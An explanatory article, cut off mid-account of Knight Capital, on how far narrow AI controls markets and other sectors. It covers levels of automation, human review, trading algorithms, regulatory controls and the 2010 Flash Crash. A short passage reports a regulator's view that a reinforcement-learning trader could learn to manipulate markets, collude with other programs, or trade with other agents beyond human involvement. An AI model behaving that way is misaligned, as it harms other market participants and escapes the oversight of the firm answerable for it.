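# Do narrow AI systems already control markets, airline booking, logistics, navigation and diagnosis?

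## What would it mean for a narrow AI system to control something?

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task, such as sorting email or assigning aircraft to gates, and cannot do others. Stock exchanges, airlines, warehouses and hospitals have relied on it for decades. Since the mid-2000s, several well-known writers on the future of AI have cited these uses as evidence of how much machines already do. A stronger claim is that narrow AI already *controls* markets, airline booking, logistics, navigation and diagnosis. Whether that is true depends on the facts of each sector and on what "control" means.

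The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the case at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), listing many working systems to rebut the belief that AI had died in the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when many AI companies failed. Software gave doctors automated readings of patients' electrocardiograms, and a program named FocalPoint analysed about 10 percent of Pap smears in the United States. Wal-Mart's software gave managers reports predicting how much of each product each shop would need each day. British Airways had an automated telephone agent that took bookings by voice. His stock-market example was a Nasdaq program that monitored other people's trades for fraud and insider dealing but did no trading itself. One mortgage lender went further and used a program to decide whether to approve applications.

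The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter list for a different purpose in *Superintelligence* (2014). Before turning to machines far more capable than people, he wanted to show how widely AI had spread and how narrow each system still was. He chose his verbs carefully: medical systems "help doctors diagnose breast cancer", route-finders offer drivers advice, and airline reservation systems "use sophisticated scheduling and pricing systems". The word "control" appears in his account of these sectors only in the trade term "inventory control systems", where he says businesses use AI techniques. He also distinguished automated trading systems that merely carry out a human fund manager's orders from those that pursue complicated strategies and adapt to the market.

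The boldest wording comes from the blogger Tim Urban's two-part essay *The AI Revolution* (2015). When a plane lands, Urban wrote, "it's not a human that decides which gate it should go to", and no human determined the ticket price either. He gave the same figure as Bostrom for high-frequency trading, more than half of the shares traded on US markets, in almost the same words, but called the traders "AI traders" where Bostrom called them "algorithmic". His claims about medicine were as modest as Bostrom's. He used the list to lead up to general AI, writing that each narrow system "quietly adds another brick" to the road towards it. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online journal, he described airline software more cautiously, as "helping an airline set ticket prices". Neither text gives enough detail to show whether an airline's software sets prices with no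 human involved or only helps to set them.

### What counts as narrow AI

Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI requires performance "at human levels or better", and Urban's list opens with a similar condition. The second part of Urban's essay, on his site Wait But Why (2015), omits the condition and defines narrow AI only as AI that specialises in one narrow task. A Cato Institute review of Kurzweil's later book likewise defines it by its specific task or limited set of tasks. The range of tasks is the better test here, because a program can control something and do it badly, for example by ordering far too much lettuce every week.

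Whether a given program counts as AI also matters little. Bostrom stressed that no sharp line separates AI from other software, and he quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Bostrom noted in 2014 that essentially every AI system in use was narrow. This is no longer true, because AI agents, which usually run on a general language model and can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, fall outside the definition of narrow AI.

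Narrow systems work in one of three ways, or in a mixture of them. The oldest way uses hand-written rules. Programmers interview experts and turn what they learn into if–then statements. MYCIN, a 1970s program for infectious diseases, had rules like this: if the patient has fungal meningitis, the stain shows no organisms, and several further conditions hold, then there is a 50 percent chance that one particular fungus is not among the causes. In 1979 expert evaluators found that MYCIN's diagnoses and treatment advice were at least as good as those of any of the human doctors they compared it with.

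Mathematical optimisation starts from a goal instead. The programmer specifies a quantity to minimise or maximise and the constraints any answer must satisfy, and the computer searches for the best answer it can find. In airport gate assignment, for example, let *x* be an assignment of flights to gates and *f*(*x*) the quantity to minimise, such as the total distance passengers walk. The program looks for the *x* that makes *f*(*x*) smallest, subject to the conditions that no two aircraft occupy a gate at once and that every aircraft fits its gate. Bostrom's example of successful scheduling is DART, a logistics planner that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

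In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a measure of error, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. Most people now associate AI with this method, but many famous systems, including DART and MYCIN, succeeded with older methods. It is also common to combine the two. FocalPoint's developers first interviewed pathologists about their criteria, then had the program learn from the work of the best of them.

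The method a system uses to choose its actions affects where human influence enters. A rule-based system follows rules that somebody wrote, and an investigator can find the rule behind an action. An optimiser's programmers wrote its objective and constraints but may not have foreseen the particular answer. In a learned model, even the criteria come from the data, so the people who chose the examples shaped the behaviour without stating it.

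### Four powers

"Control" can mean four things: choosing each action, being able to stop it in time, setting the goal and limits, and being responsible for the result. Different parties can have these roles, even in a system as simple as a spam filter.

Kurzweil described his own spam filter. He gave the program one folder of spam and one of good mail, and it learned the statistical differences between them. It then sorted incoming messages by itself, moving two to three hundred a day to the spam folder and letting through more than a hundred. So it chose several hundred actions a day without anyone approving them. Kurzweil could reverse a mistake by retrieving the message from the spam folder, but he might not do so in time, for example if the message was an invitation and he found it after the party.

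People chose the goal and limits, and that gave them power over many individual decisions. Suppose a filter estimates the probability *p* that a message is spam. Binning a good message does harm *a*, and delivering spam does harm *b*. The expected harm of binning is (1 − *p*)*a* and that of delivering is *pb*, so the filter should bin a message only when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a lost message is 99 times as bad as an unwanted one, the threshold is 0.99. Whoever picks *a* and *b* therefore decides how the filter will treat thousands of messages they will never see.

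Who is held responsible also matters. If the filter hides a client's contract, the client will complain to the person or firm that failed to reply, and any lawsuit would be against them too.

People can also automate the decision to stop a system. Exchanges use automatic trading halts because prices can move faster than people can respond, and one of these halts took effect during the 2010 Flash Crash. People then control when trading stops only through the limits they set beforehand.

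### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers studied divided control long before the current interest in AI, and some of the most influential work was on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the work of remote-controlled vehicles that search for and recover objects under water. In the same period, an operator could program an experimental arm at MIT to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the force passed a limit that the operator had set, the nut was still on the thread and the arm turned it again. The program controlled each turn, but the operator set the goal and the force limit, and could press a stop button or seize the control stick at any moment.

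Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation for such arrangements. In the form that later researchers usually give, they run as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
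| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, in which the system recommends and a person decides. At level 5 the person is still *in the loop*, meaning that no action takes effect until someone approves it. From level 6, the system acts unless someone objects. A person who watches such a system and can intervene is *on the loop*. At level 7, a person is on the loop only if the action is slow enough to interrupt or easy enough to undo. People are *out of the loop* when nobody approves the action and nobody can step in, as is usually the case at levels 8 to 10.

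A single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The electrocardiogram software on Kurzweil's list automated much of the analysis and left choosing and carrying out treatment to the doctor. Wal-Mart's forecasts, as he described them, also stopped at the analysis. The systems that approve or decline card payments, which Bostrom mentions, carry out all four stages while the customer waits.

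Automating the early stages still affects the later ones. If software selects the three options on the screen, the person choosing among them cannot pick one that it left out. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A clerk who once placed orders and now watches a program place them is doing a different job, and may do it less well.

The ten-level scale wrongly treats control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the computer gains the person must lose. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample. The computer releases and reapplies the brakes far faster than a foot could, which lets the driver keep steering during an emergency stop. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, also agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this family may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where predictions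 often differ from real-life observations. The levels and stages are best taken as a vocabulary for describing a system's design. Predicting how its operators will behave requires evidence from real workplaces.

The scale also leaves out two of the four powers. An ordinary thermostat ranks near the top of the scale for most of the day because it switches the boiler on and off without notifying anyone, but the household chose the temperature and pays the gas bill.

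### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomous" is ambiguous in much the same way as "control". A system has *operational autonomy* when it acts without a person approving each action, as spam filters and thermostats do. It would have *goal autonomy* if it could choose or change its own aims, and not just the means to a given aim. The learning thermostat on Urban's list comes a little closer to this than an ordinary one because it learns a household's routine and adjusts the heating to match. But it still pursues the purpose its makers gave it, and nothing it learns about the routine will change that purpose. Kurzweil joked about this distinction. After saying that the economy would grind to a halt if every AI system stopped, he added that the systems were not yet smart enough to organise such a conspiracy.

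*Human autonomy* is people's ability to direct their own affairs, which includes understanding and contesting decisions about them. Greater operational autonomy can increase or reduce it. A good spam filter frees up time for its user. A program that rejects mortgage applications for reasons no one at the bank can explain makes it harder for applicants to understand or contest the decision. This is true even if the program is more accurate than the loan officer it replaced, and even though it has no goals of its own.

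### When human review is meaningful

Organisations often respond to worries that an AI system is in control by promising that a person reviews its output. Such review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the decision.

A loan officer needs time, information, skill and authority to review a program's refusals. An officer with four hundred files to clear by the evening can do little more than click. An officer with an hour per file but only a score to look at has nothing to compare the score with. A full file is of little use to someone who has never learned to assess a self-employed applicant's income. Even an experienced officer with the full file and enough time reviews nothing if the bank's system rejects any override, meaning a decision by the officer to replace the program's output with their own choice. Officers can also lack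 authority without a formal ban. If the bank asks for a written justification for every override and none for every agreement, officers will learn that agreeing is easier.

Even a reviewer with all four can make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret, since the program may nearly always be right or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output. The only way to tell is to examine their decisions on cases where the program was wrong.

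## Who decides when a share is bought or sold?

A share-trading program may respond to data only microseconds (millionths of a second) old, so nobody can review its orders one by one, the way a loan officer can review a bank's loan refusals. People instead choose the program's strategy, test it, limit what it can do and watch it run.

### The order book

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Part of a book might look like this:

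| Shares wanted | Buyers' price | Sellers' price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $99.95 | $100.05 | 300 |
| 400 | $99.94 | $100.06 | 700 |
| 1,200 | $99.93 | $100.08 | 500 |

The highest price any buyer offers, $99.95, is the *bid*, and the lowest price any seller will accept, $100.05, is the *ask*. The gap between them is the *spread*, and their average, here $100, is the *mid-price*. A buyer who wants 100 shares immediately can have them for $100.05 each, while a more patient buyer can offer $99.96 and wait for a seller.

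The exchange's software matches buyers with sellers, usually by best price and then by earliest order. A program therefore completes the trade even when two people typed in the orders, but it has no discretion over whom to match.

A *market maker* is a firm that offers to buy and to sell the same share at the same time. If it buys at $99.95 and sells at $100.05, it earns ten cents a share. It can lose money if the price falls while it holds shares, so it has to keep adjusting its buying and selling prices as the market moves.

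### From data to order

The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, has examined some of the programs that decide when to buy or sell shares. Its *Algorithmic Trading* (2023) gives a simplified description of a program that several high-frequency trading firms used. These firms rely on processing signals and sending orders extremely fast.

The program starts with a live feed of changes to the order book. It turns the feed into *features*, numbers that describe the state of the market, such as the recent price trend or the imbalance between buyers and sellers. A common measure of the imbalance is (*B* − *A*)/(*B* + *A*), where *B* is the number of shares wanted at the best bid and *A* the number offered at the best ask. In the book above that is (900 − 300)/(900 + 300), or 0.5, which means more shares are wanted than offered. The program may calculate the same feature over the last microsecond,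 the last ten and the last twenty, so a model can easily have hundreds or thousands of features.

A model then combines the features into a predicted price. The simplest models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and the most complex are neural networks. The firm trains the model on past data. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study of Dutch firms that the regulator AFM carried out in 2022, found that these models did not use fundamental analysis, the study of what a company is worth. They relied mainly on the order book, and the newest data were usually the most useful.

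A hand-written rule turns the prediction into an action. For instance, the program buys if the predicted price is above the current one. In an example from the AFM, traders agree that a price that has risen more than 1 percent in ten seconds will keep rising, and a programmer writes that into the code. The firm later replaces the traders' test with a machine-learning model that has a thousand features, but keeps the instruction to buy when the price is about to rise. At the firms in the study, programmers had hard-coded the possible actions, which amounted to sending, changing or cancelling orders.

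Suppose the program decides to buy 200 shares at $100.05. Before the order leaves the firm, other software checks it against limits on price, value and number of shares, and confirms that the program has not sent too many messages or repeated the same trade too often. An order that fails any check never reaches the exchange. This one passes, and the exchange fills it from the 300 shares on offer. Only 100 are now left at that price, so the imbalance rises to 0.8, and the firm owns 200 more shares than before. The program uses both changes in its next decision. No one approved the purchase, and usually no one will ever look at it.

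Other traders can influence these choices by changing the order book that the model uses. *Spoofing* means placing orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others about supply or demand. A model that treats many buy orders as a sign of a rising price may predict a rise even when the orders are fake. The AFM warned that a firm might take longer to notice that someone was misleading its program because the model has so many overlapping features.

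### A worked quote

Market makers must also decide how far to move their quotes when they hold more shares than they want. Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a well-known mathematical model of this problem in 2008. It is much simpler than a working system, but it shows clearly which choices people make and which the program makes.

The model first calculates a *reservation price*, which is what a share is worth to the firm given what it already holds:

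*r* = *s* − *qγσ*²(*T* − *t*)

Here *s* is the mid-price, *q* the number of shares the firm holds, *γ* its aversion to risk, *σ*² the variance of the price per unit of time, and *T* − *t* the time left until the end of trading. The more shares the firm holds, the lower its reservation price, because each extra share adds to its risk. The firm then places its bid and ask at equal distances below and above *r*, with a total spread of

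*γσ*²(*T* − *t*) + (2/*γ*) ln(1 + *γ*/*κ*)

The number *κ* measures how quickly trades become rarer as a quote moves away from the mid-price. The first term compensates the firm for risk, and the second balances earning more on each trade against trading more often.

Suppose the mid-price is $100 and the firm holds 5 shares, with *γ* = 0.01, *σ*²(*T* − *t*) = 1 and *κ* = 20. The reservation price is 100 − 5 × 0.01 × 1, or $99.95. The spread is 0.01 + 200 × ln(1.0005), or about 11 cents. Putting half the spread on each side of the reservation price gives a bid near $99.895 and an ask near $100.005. A real program would round these to the price steps the exchange allows.

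With no shares in hand, the firm would have quoted about $99.945 and $100.055. Holding five shares lowers both quotes by five cents, which makes the firm more likely to sell and less likely to buy. In the model, the rate of trades at a distance *δ* from the mid-price is assumed to be proportional to e^(−*κδ*). The ask is half a cent from the mid-price and the bid is ten and a half cents from it, so the firm's next trade is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be a sale as a purchase. Once the firm sells a share, *q* drops to 4 and both quotes rise by a cent.

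A person chose the model, the time horizon and the value of *γ*. The firm estimates *σ*² and *κ* from market data. The program set the prices of $99.895 and $100.005, and it will reset them whenever the mid-price or the firm's holding changes, possibly thousands of times before anyone checks on it.

Still, the person's choice of *γ* affects every quote, much as the costs *a* and *b* affected every message in the spam filter. If someone doubles *γ* to 0.02, the quotes fall to about $99.84 and $99.96. The firm then offers to sell below the mid-price, accepting less money to sell its shares sooner.

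The model's main omission is prediction. It treats price changes as random, whereas the Dutch firms used machine learning to forecast them. A firm could combine the two approaches by using its predicted price in place of *s*.

### Programs that carry out a person's trade

The program described so far decides whether to trade, and the AFM calls this a *trading algorithm*. An *execution algorithm* carries out a trade that someone else has already decided on, usually in small pieces.

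Suppose the manager of a pension fund decides to sell 100,000 shares in a company. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the manager gives the order to an execution algorithm. A common type is designed to sell at close to the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. If a fifth of the day's trading normally happens in the first hour, the program might sell about 20,000 shares in that hour. The manager decides which share to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how much, and the program sets the timing of each smaller order and often its price.

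The manager decided that the fund would sell, but no person chose to sell 140 shares at 10:42.

EU law counts both kinds of program as algorithmic trading. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, trading is algorithmic if a program sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. A program that only chooses which exchange to send the order to does not count. Trading is still algorithmic if a trader has to authorise each order before it goes out, which would put that trader in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided the trader then places the order without an algorithm. Official figures for algorithmic trading therefore include many trades that a person decided to make and some that a person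 approved.

### How much trading is automated?

Algorithms accounted for 74 percent of transactions on Dutch trading venues in November 2020, according to the AFM. The figure covers every type of asset and both kinds of algorithm. It doesn't show how many of those trades began with a person's decision.

A second Dutch figure is easy to confuse with the first. AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, which summarises the regulator's 2022 study, reports that at four major firms that trade with their own money, 80 to 100 percent of algorithms for heavily traded instruments, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. This figure counts the firms' algorithms, so it does not measure how much of the market's trading involves machine learning. The AFM also cautioned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general.

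Japan publishes more recent and more detailed figures. The Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) gives the share of activity that came from registered high-speed traders, which numbered 55 at the end of June 2025. The figures below cover the first half of that year.

| Share due to high-speed traders | Tokyo Stock Exchange (shares) | Osaka Exchange (futures and options) |
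|---|---|---|
| New orders | about 75% | about 99% |
| Cancelled orders | about 85% | about 99% |
| Executed orders | 30–40% | about 65% |
| Value traded | about a third | 35–50% |

High-speed traders in Tokyo sent three quarters of new orders but did only about a third of the trading by value. One reason for such a gap, shown in the worked quote, is that a market maker replaces its quotes whenever the price or its own holding changes, so it cancels most of its orders before anyone accepts them. Machines can therefore look more dominant when measured by share of orders than by share of money. But the Japanese figures leave out slower algorithms, including many that trade for pension funds and banks, so total automation is higher than the table suggests.

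Market making accounted for only about 15 percent of the value that high-speed traders exchanged in Tokyo, while strategies that bet on the direction of prices made up about 45 percent.

In India, the Business Standard editorial *Trading with machine* used National Stock Exchange data to argue that algorithms now dominate every segment of the market. In the EU, ESMA wrote in February 2026 that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", though it gave no percentage. Bostrom and Urban's figure for the United States is over a decade old and covers only high-frequency trading.

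Together, the figures support the claim that programs choose the details of most orders in several large markets. They are much weaker evidence about who decides to invest, because a pension fund's sale of shares counts as automated if an algorithm executes it.

### What people do before trading starts

EU rules called RTS 6 govern how firms test, limit and monitor their algorithms, and firms in the UK follow a version of the same rules. Firms must test a program away from the live market before they use it, and test it again after any material change. ESMA calls it good practice to consider retesting when a firm retrains a machine-learning component. ESMA also warned that many small adjustments can add up to a large change in behaviour that no one has tested.

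The AFM observed that learned models use so many features that it may be impossible, even with testing, to know in advance how one will trade in every situation. Test environments may also fail to reproduce how algorithms affect one another. The AFM found that one market maker's program was reacting to its own orders. When it detected a new order that it had placed itself, it cancelled its orders. The cancellation then led it to place a new order, and the cycle repeated many times in a short period.

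Firms therefore release algorithms into the live market in slow stages, as the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found when it examined ten firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Some of the ten began with small pilot trades and studied the results closely. Many required several departments to approve a new algorithm, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor.

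People also set the limits that every order must meet. RTS 6 names five kinds: a permitted price range, a maximum value, a maximum number of shares, a maximum number of messages, and a cap on how many times a strategy can repeat. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set these limits together. A *hard block*, which the trader cannot override alone, should stop any order that breaks one. ESMA also recommends *soft blocks*, which are warnings at a lower threshold that the trader may dismiss.

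Hard blocks apply to people as well as programs. In May 2022 a trader mistyped the size of a large order and an algorithm began to carry it out in small pieces, causing a brief crash in European share prices. A limit on each piece alone would miss this kind of mistake, so ESMA expects firms to check the whole order as well.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a similar safeguard, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must manage those controls itself, even when the orders come from a client.

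### Who can stop a program, and who answers for it?

While a program is trading, only other software is fast enough to stop an individual order, but people can stop later orders. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff independent of that trader to monitor trading in real time. ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent enough for the risk role.

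When an alert appears, staff can cancel orders, turn off one algorithm or withdraw from a market. The last resort is a *kill switch*, which immediately cancels all the firm's outstanding orders and stops new ones, but does not reverse completed trades. Staff are therefore on the loop for the program as a whole, but out of the loop for most individual trades.

Supervising a program well also requires understanding it. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of algorithmic trading, enough skill to follow up alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. These requirements come close to the conditions for meaningful human review, but staff would also need time to consider each order, which no rule can give them.

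The 2025 FCA review found that firms' trading software met the required standard more consistently than their supervision of it did. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many blocked any order that broke a limit before it left their systems. But compliance staff at some firms lacked strong technical knowledge, which made it harder for them to challenge how the algorithms traded, and some had only a weak understanding of how the controls worked. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company to run the simulations, and some did not have a good understanding of how it had developed the algorithms.

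The regulator relied largely on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings, so "adequate" does not mean that it had seen the controls work in a crisis. Ten firms are also too few to show how common weak compliance knowledge is. Such weakness still matters, because a compliance officer who does not understand an algorithm may approve it without really reviewing it.

But many of the Dutch firms told the AFM that they only needed to monitor what an algorithm did, not understand how it reached its decisions. They had a point, since a limit on order size works equally well whether or not anyone can explain the order, but it does not separate honest orders from those meant to mislead. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to disrupt the market, someone has to explain its behaviour to establish whether the trading was legitimate.

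The firm is responsible for what its program does. ESMA says this holds even if the firm bought the algorithm from an outside supplier, and that the firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's agreement. A broker that lets clients trade through its systems must make sure those clients follow the rules. No one can avoid responsibility by arguing that the model was too complicated to understand.

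### Learning systems and AI agents

In the programs the AFM studied in 2022, machine learning improved the prediction, but people had written the possible responses in advance. *Reinforcement learning* would leave more of the decision to the program. The system tries different actions, usually in a simulation, and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring it closer to a target such as profit. It might learn that the most profitable move in certain market conditions is to place a buy order at the fifth-best price. A programmer still chooses the target and the list of possible actions, but does not know beforehand which action the system will take.

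None of the firms in the AFM study traded with such systems, though most thought the technique promising. The AFM thought such a program would probably learn to manipulate the market if that was profitable, even if nobody intended it to. It might also learn to collude with other programs.

ESMA reported that by February 2026 certain firms were using more advanced AI to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then acted on these signals and sent the orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA wrote that the more advanced technology can include reinforcement learning and generative AI, but did not estimate how many firms used either.

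A firm might go further and ask an AI agent to research a company, choose a strategy and place the trades. Such an agent would no longer be narrow AI, so its use would not support the claim that narrow systems control markets. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, a factsheet from April 2026, calls for clear rules on accountability before firms use AI trading agents more widely. It also raises the possibility that agents will find ways to trade with one another without human involvement. AFM calls the factsheet exploratory, and it does not measure how many agents are trading, so it is better evidence of AFM's concerns than of current practice.

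Existing rules apply to much of this. An agent that chose the price or timing of an order would appear to fall within ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading, and the firm using it would need the same limits, monitoring and kill switch as for other trading algorithms. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the AFM told firms that it expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable, with clear accountability. It announced that in the third quarter of 2026 it would ask a number of investment firms and banks for their self-assessment reports on their systems.

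## What happens when trading systems fail faster than people can react?

Regulators have reconstructed several trading failures almost second by second, so we can see when a person could still have stepped in. That was usually early on, when few people knew anything was wrong.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes and recovered most of that loss within about fifteen. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to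 $2.65 billion, so a large sale would push the price down further than usual.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm whose only target was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. The company set no minimum price or duration, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

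Tying sales to trading volume is a problem because volume counts how often contracts change hands, which can be high even when hardly anyone wants to keep them. Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 4,500 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell those contracts to one another, volume rises and the program sells faster, although no new buyer has appeared.

According to the joint report, high-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, until they had bought about 3,300 more than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell 3 percent. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, yet added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

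At 2:45:28, software at CME Group's futures exchange stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51.

No person could have done much in those last 14 seconds. But staff at Waddell & Reed could have set a price limit before the sale started, and they then had 13 minutes to slow the program or turn it off.

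The crash also spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. They had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some switched to manual trading but could handle only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

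Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. The only offers left for some shares were *stub quotes*, absurd prices that market makers posted just to meet their duty to quote something. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. People could not stop such trades in time, but after the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

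### Who or what caused it?

The day after the regulators' report came out, CME Group (2010) objected to the weight it gave to the large sale. CME Group pointed out that Waddell & Reed had made less than 5 percent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of Waddell & Reed's selling came later, while the price was rising. Waddell & Reed said, in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

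Neither argument is very strong. The market was not in a normal state, and in the previous twelve months only two one-day sales had been as large. CME Group's 5 percent is a share of total volume, which high-frequency traders had inflated by passing the same contracts back and forth. A more useful comparison leaves those traders out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. That left a gap of 30,000, and Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000. Other traders might have behaved differently without the sale, so these figures can't settle the matter, but they show how a sale that made up a small share of total volume could account for much of the excess selling.

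The case against high-frequency traders is more mixed. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records identifying the account behind every E-Mini trade. They sorted 15,422 accounts by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. The combined holdings of these 16 moved much the same way on 6 May as on the three days before, which suggests that they did not trigger the crash by changing how they traded.

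But their usual behaviour made it worse. When the price was about to move, they tended to take the last few contracts at the old price before slower traders could, which made the price move sooner. This matters little in a calm market, but it speeds up a fall. The joint report relied partly on an early version of this research, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader. He had used a program to keep several very large sell orders a few price steps above the best ask and move them whenever the market moved, so almost none of them traded. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book on 6 May, until Sarao cancelled them at 2:40. He admitted to spoofing and contributing to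 the imbalance between sell and buy orders.

Sarao admitted, as part of a settlement, to contributing to an imbalance, which is a weaker charge than causing a crash. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. They reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the best price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price changes. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to the fake orders, because outsiders do not know how those programs worked. Their simulation supported the regulators' explanation that a large, badly timed sale in a nervous market caused the crash.

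CME Group and Kirilenko's team both credited the five-second pause with helping the market recover. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered at once. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this finding preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

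### Halts that nobody has to order

Regulators responded to the crash by extending *circuit breakers*, automatic halts in trading after a large price move. Under US rules that took effect in 2013, software calculates each share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far from it. For most large companies, the limit is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Under these rules, Accenture's share price could not have fallen to one cent in three minutes.

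All US share trading also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The Flash Crash would have triggered the first halt under these rules, but the limits in force in 2010 were looser and the crash did not reach them.

Circuit breakers are automated checks on automated trading. They apply rules that officials and exchanges wrote months or years in advance, so nobody has to agree to a halt on the day.

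A five-second halt gives programs time to send new orders, but people barely have time to read the alert. In a halt of five or fifteen minutes, people can check whether the prices are real, call clients and decide whether to keep trading. A market-wide halt also avoids the problem of May 2010, when buyers left one by one while sell orders kept arriving.

### Knight Capital

Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they only partly protect against faults in a firm's own software. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a program that nobody had meant to run. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

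Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades and determined when it should stop, and they never retested Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

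The router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 a.m. on the day of the launch until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who read and understood one before the market opened could have prevented the loss.

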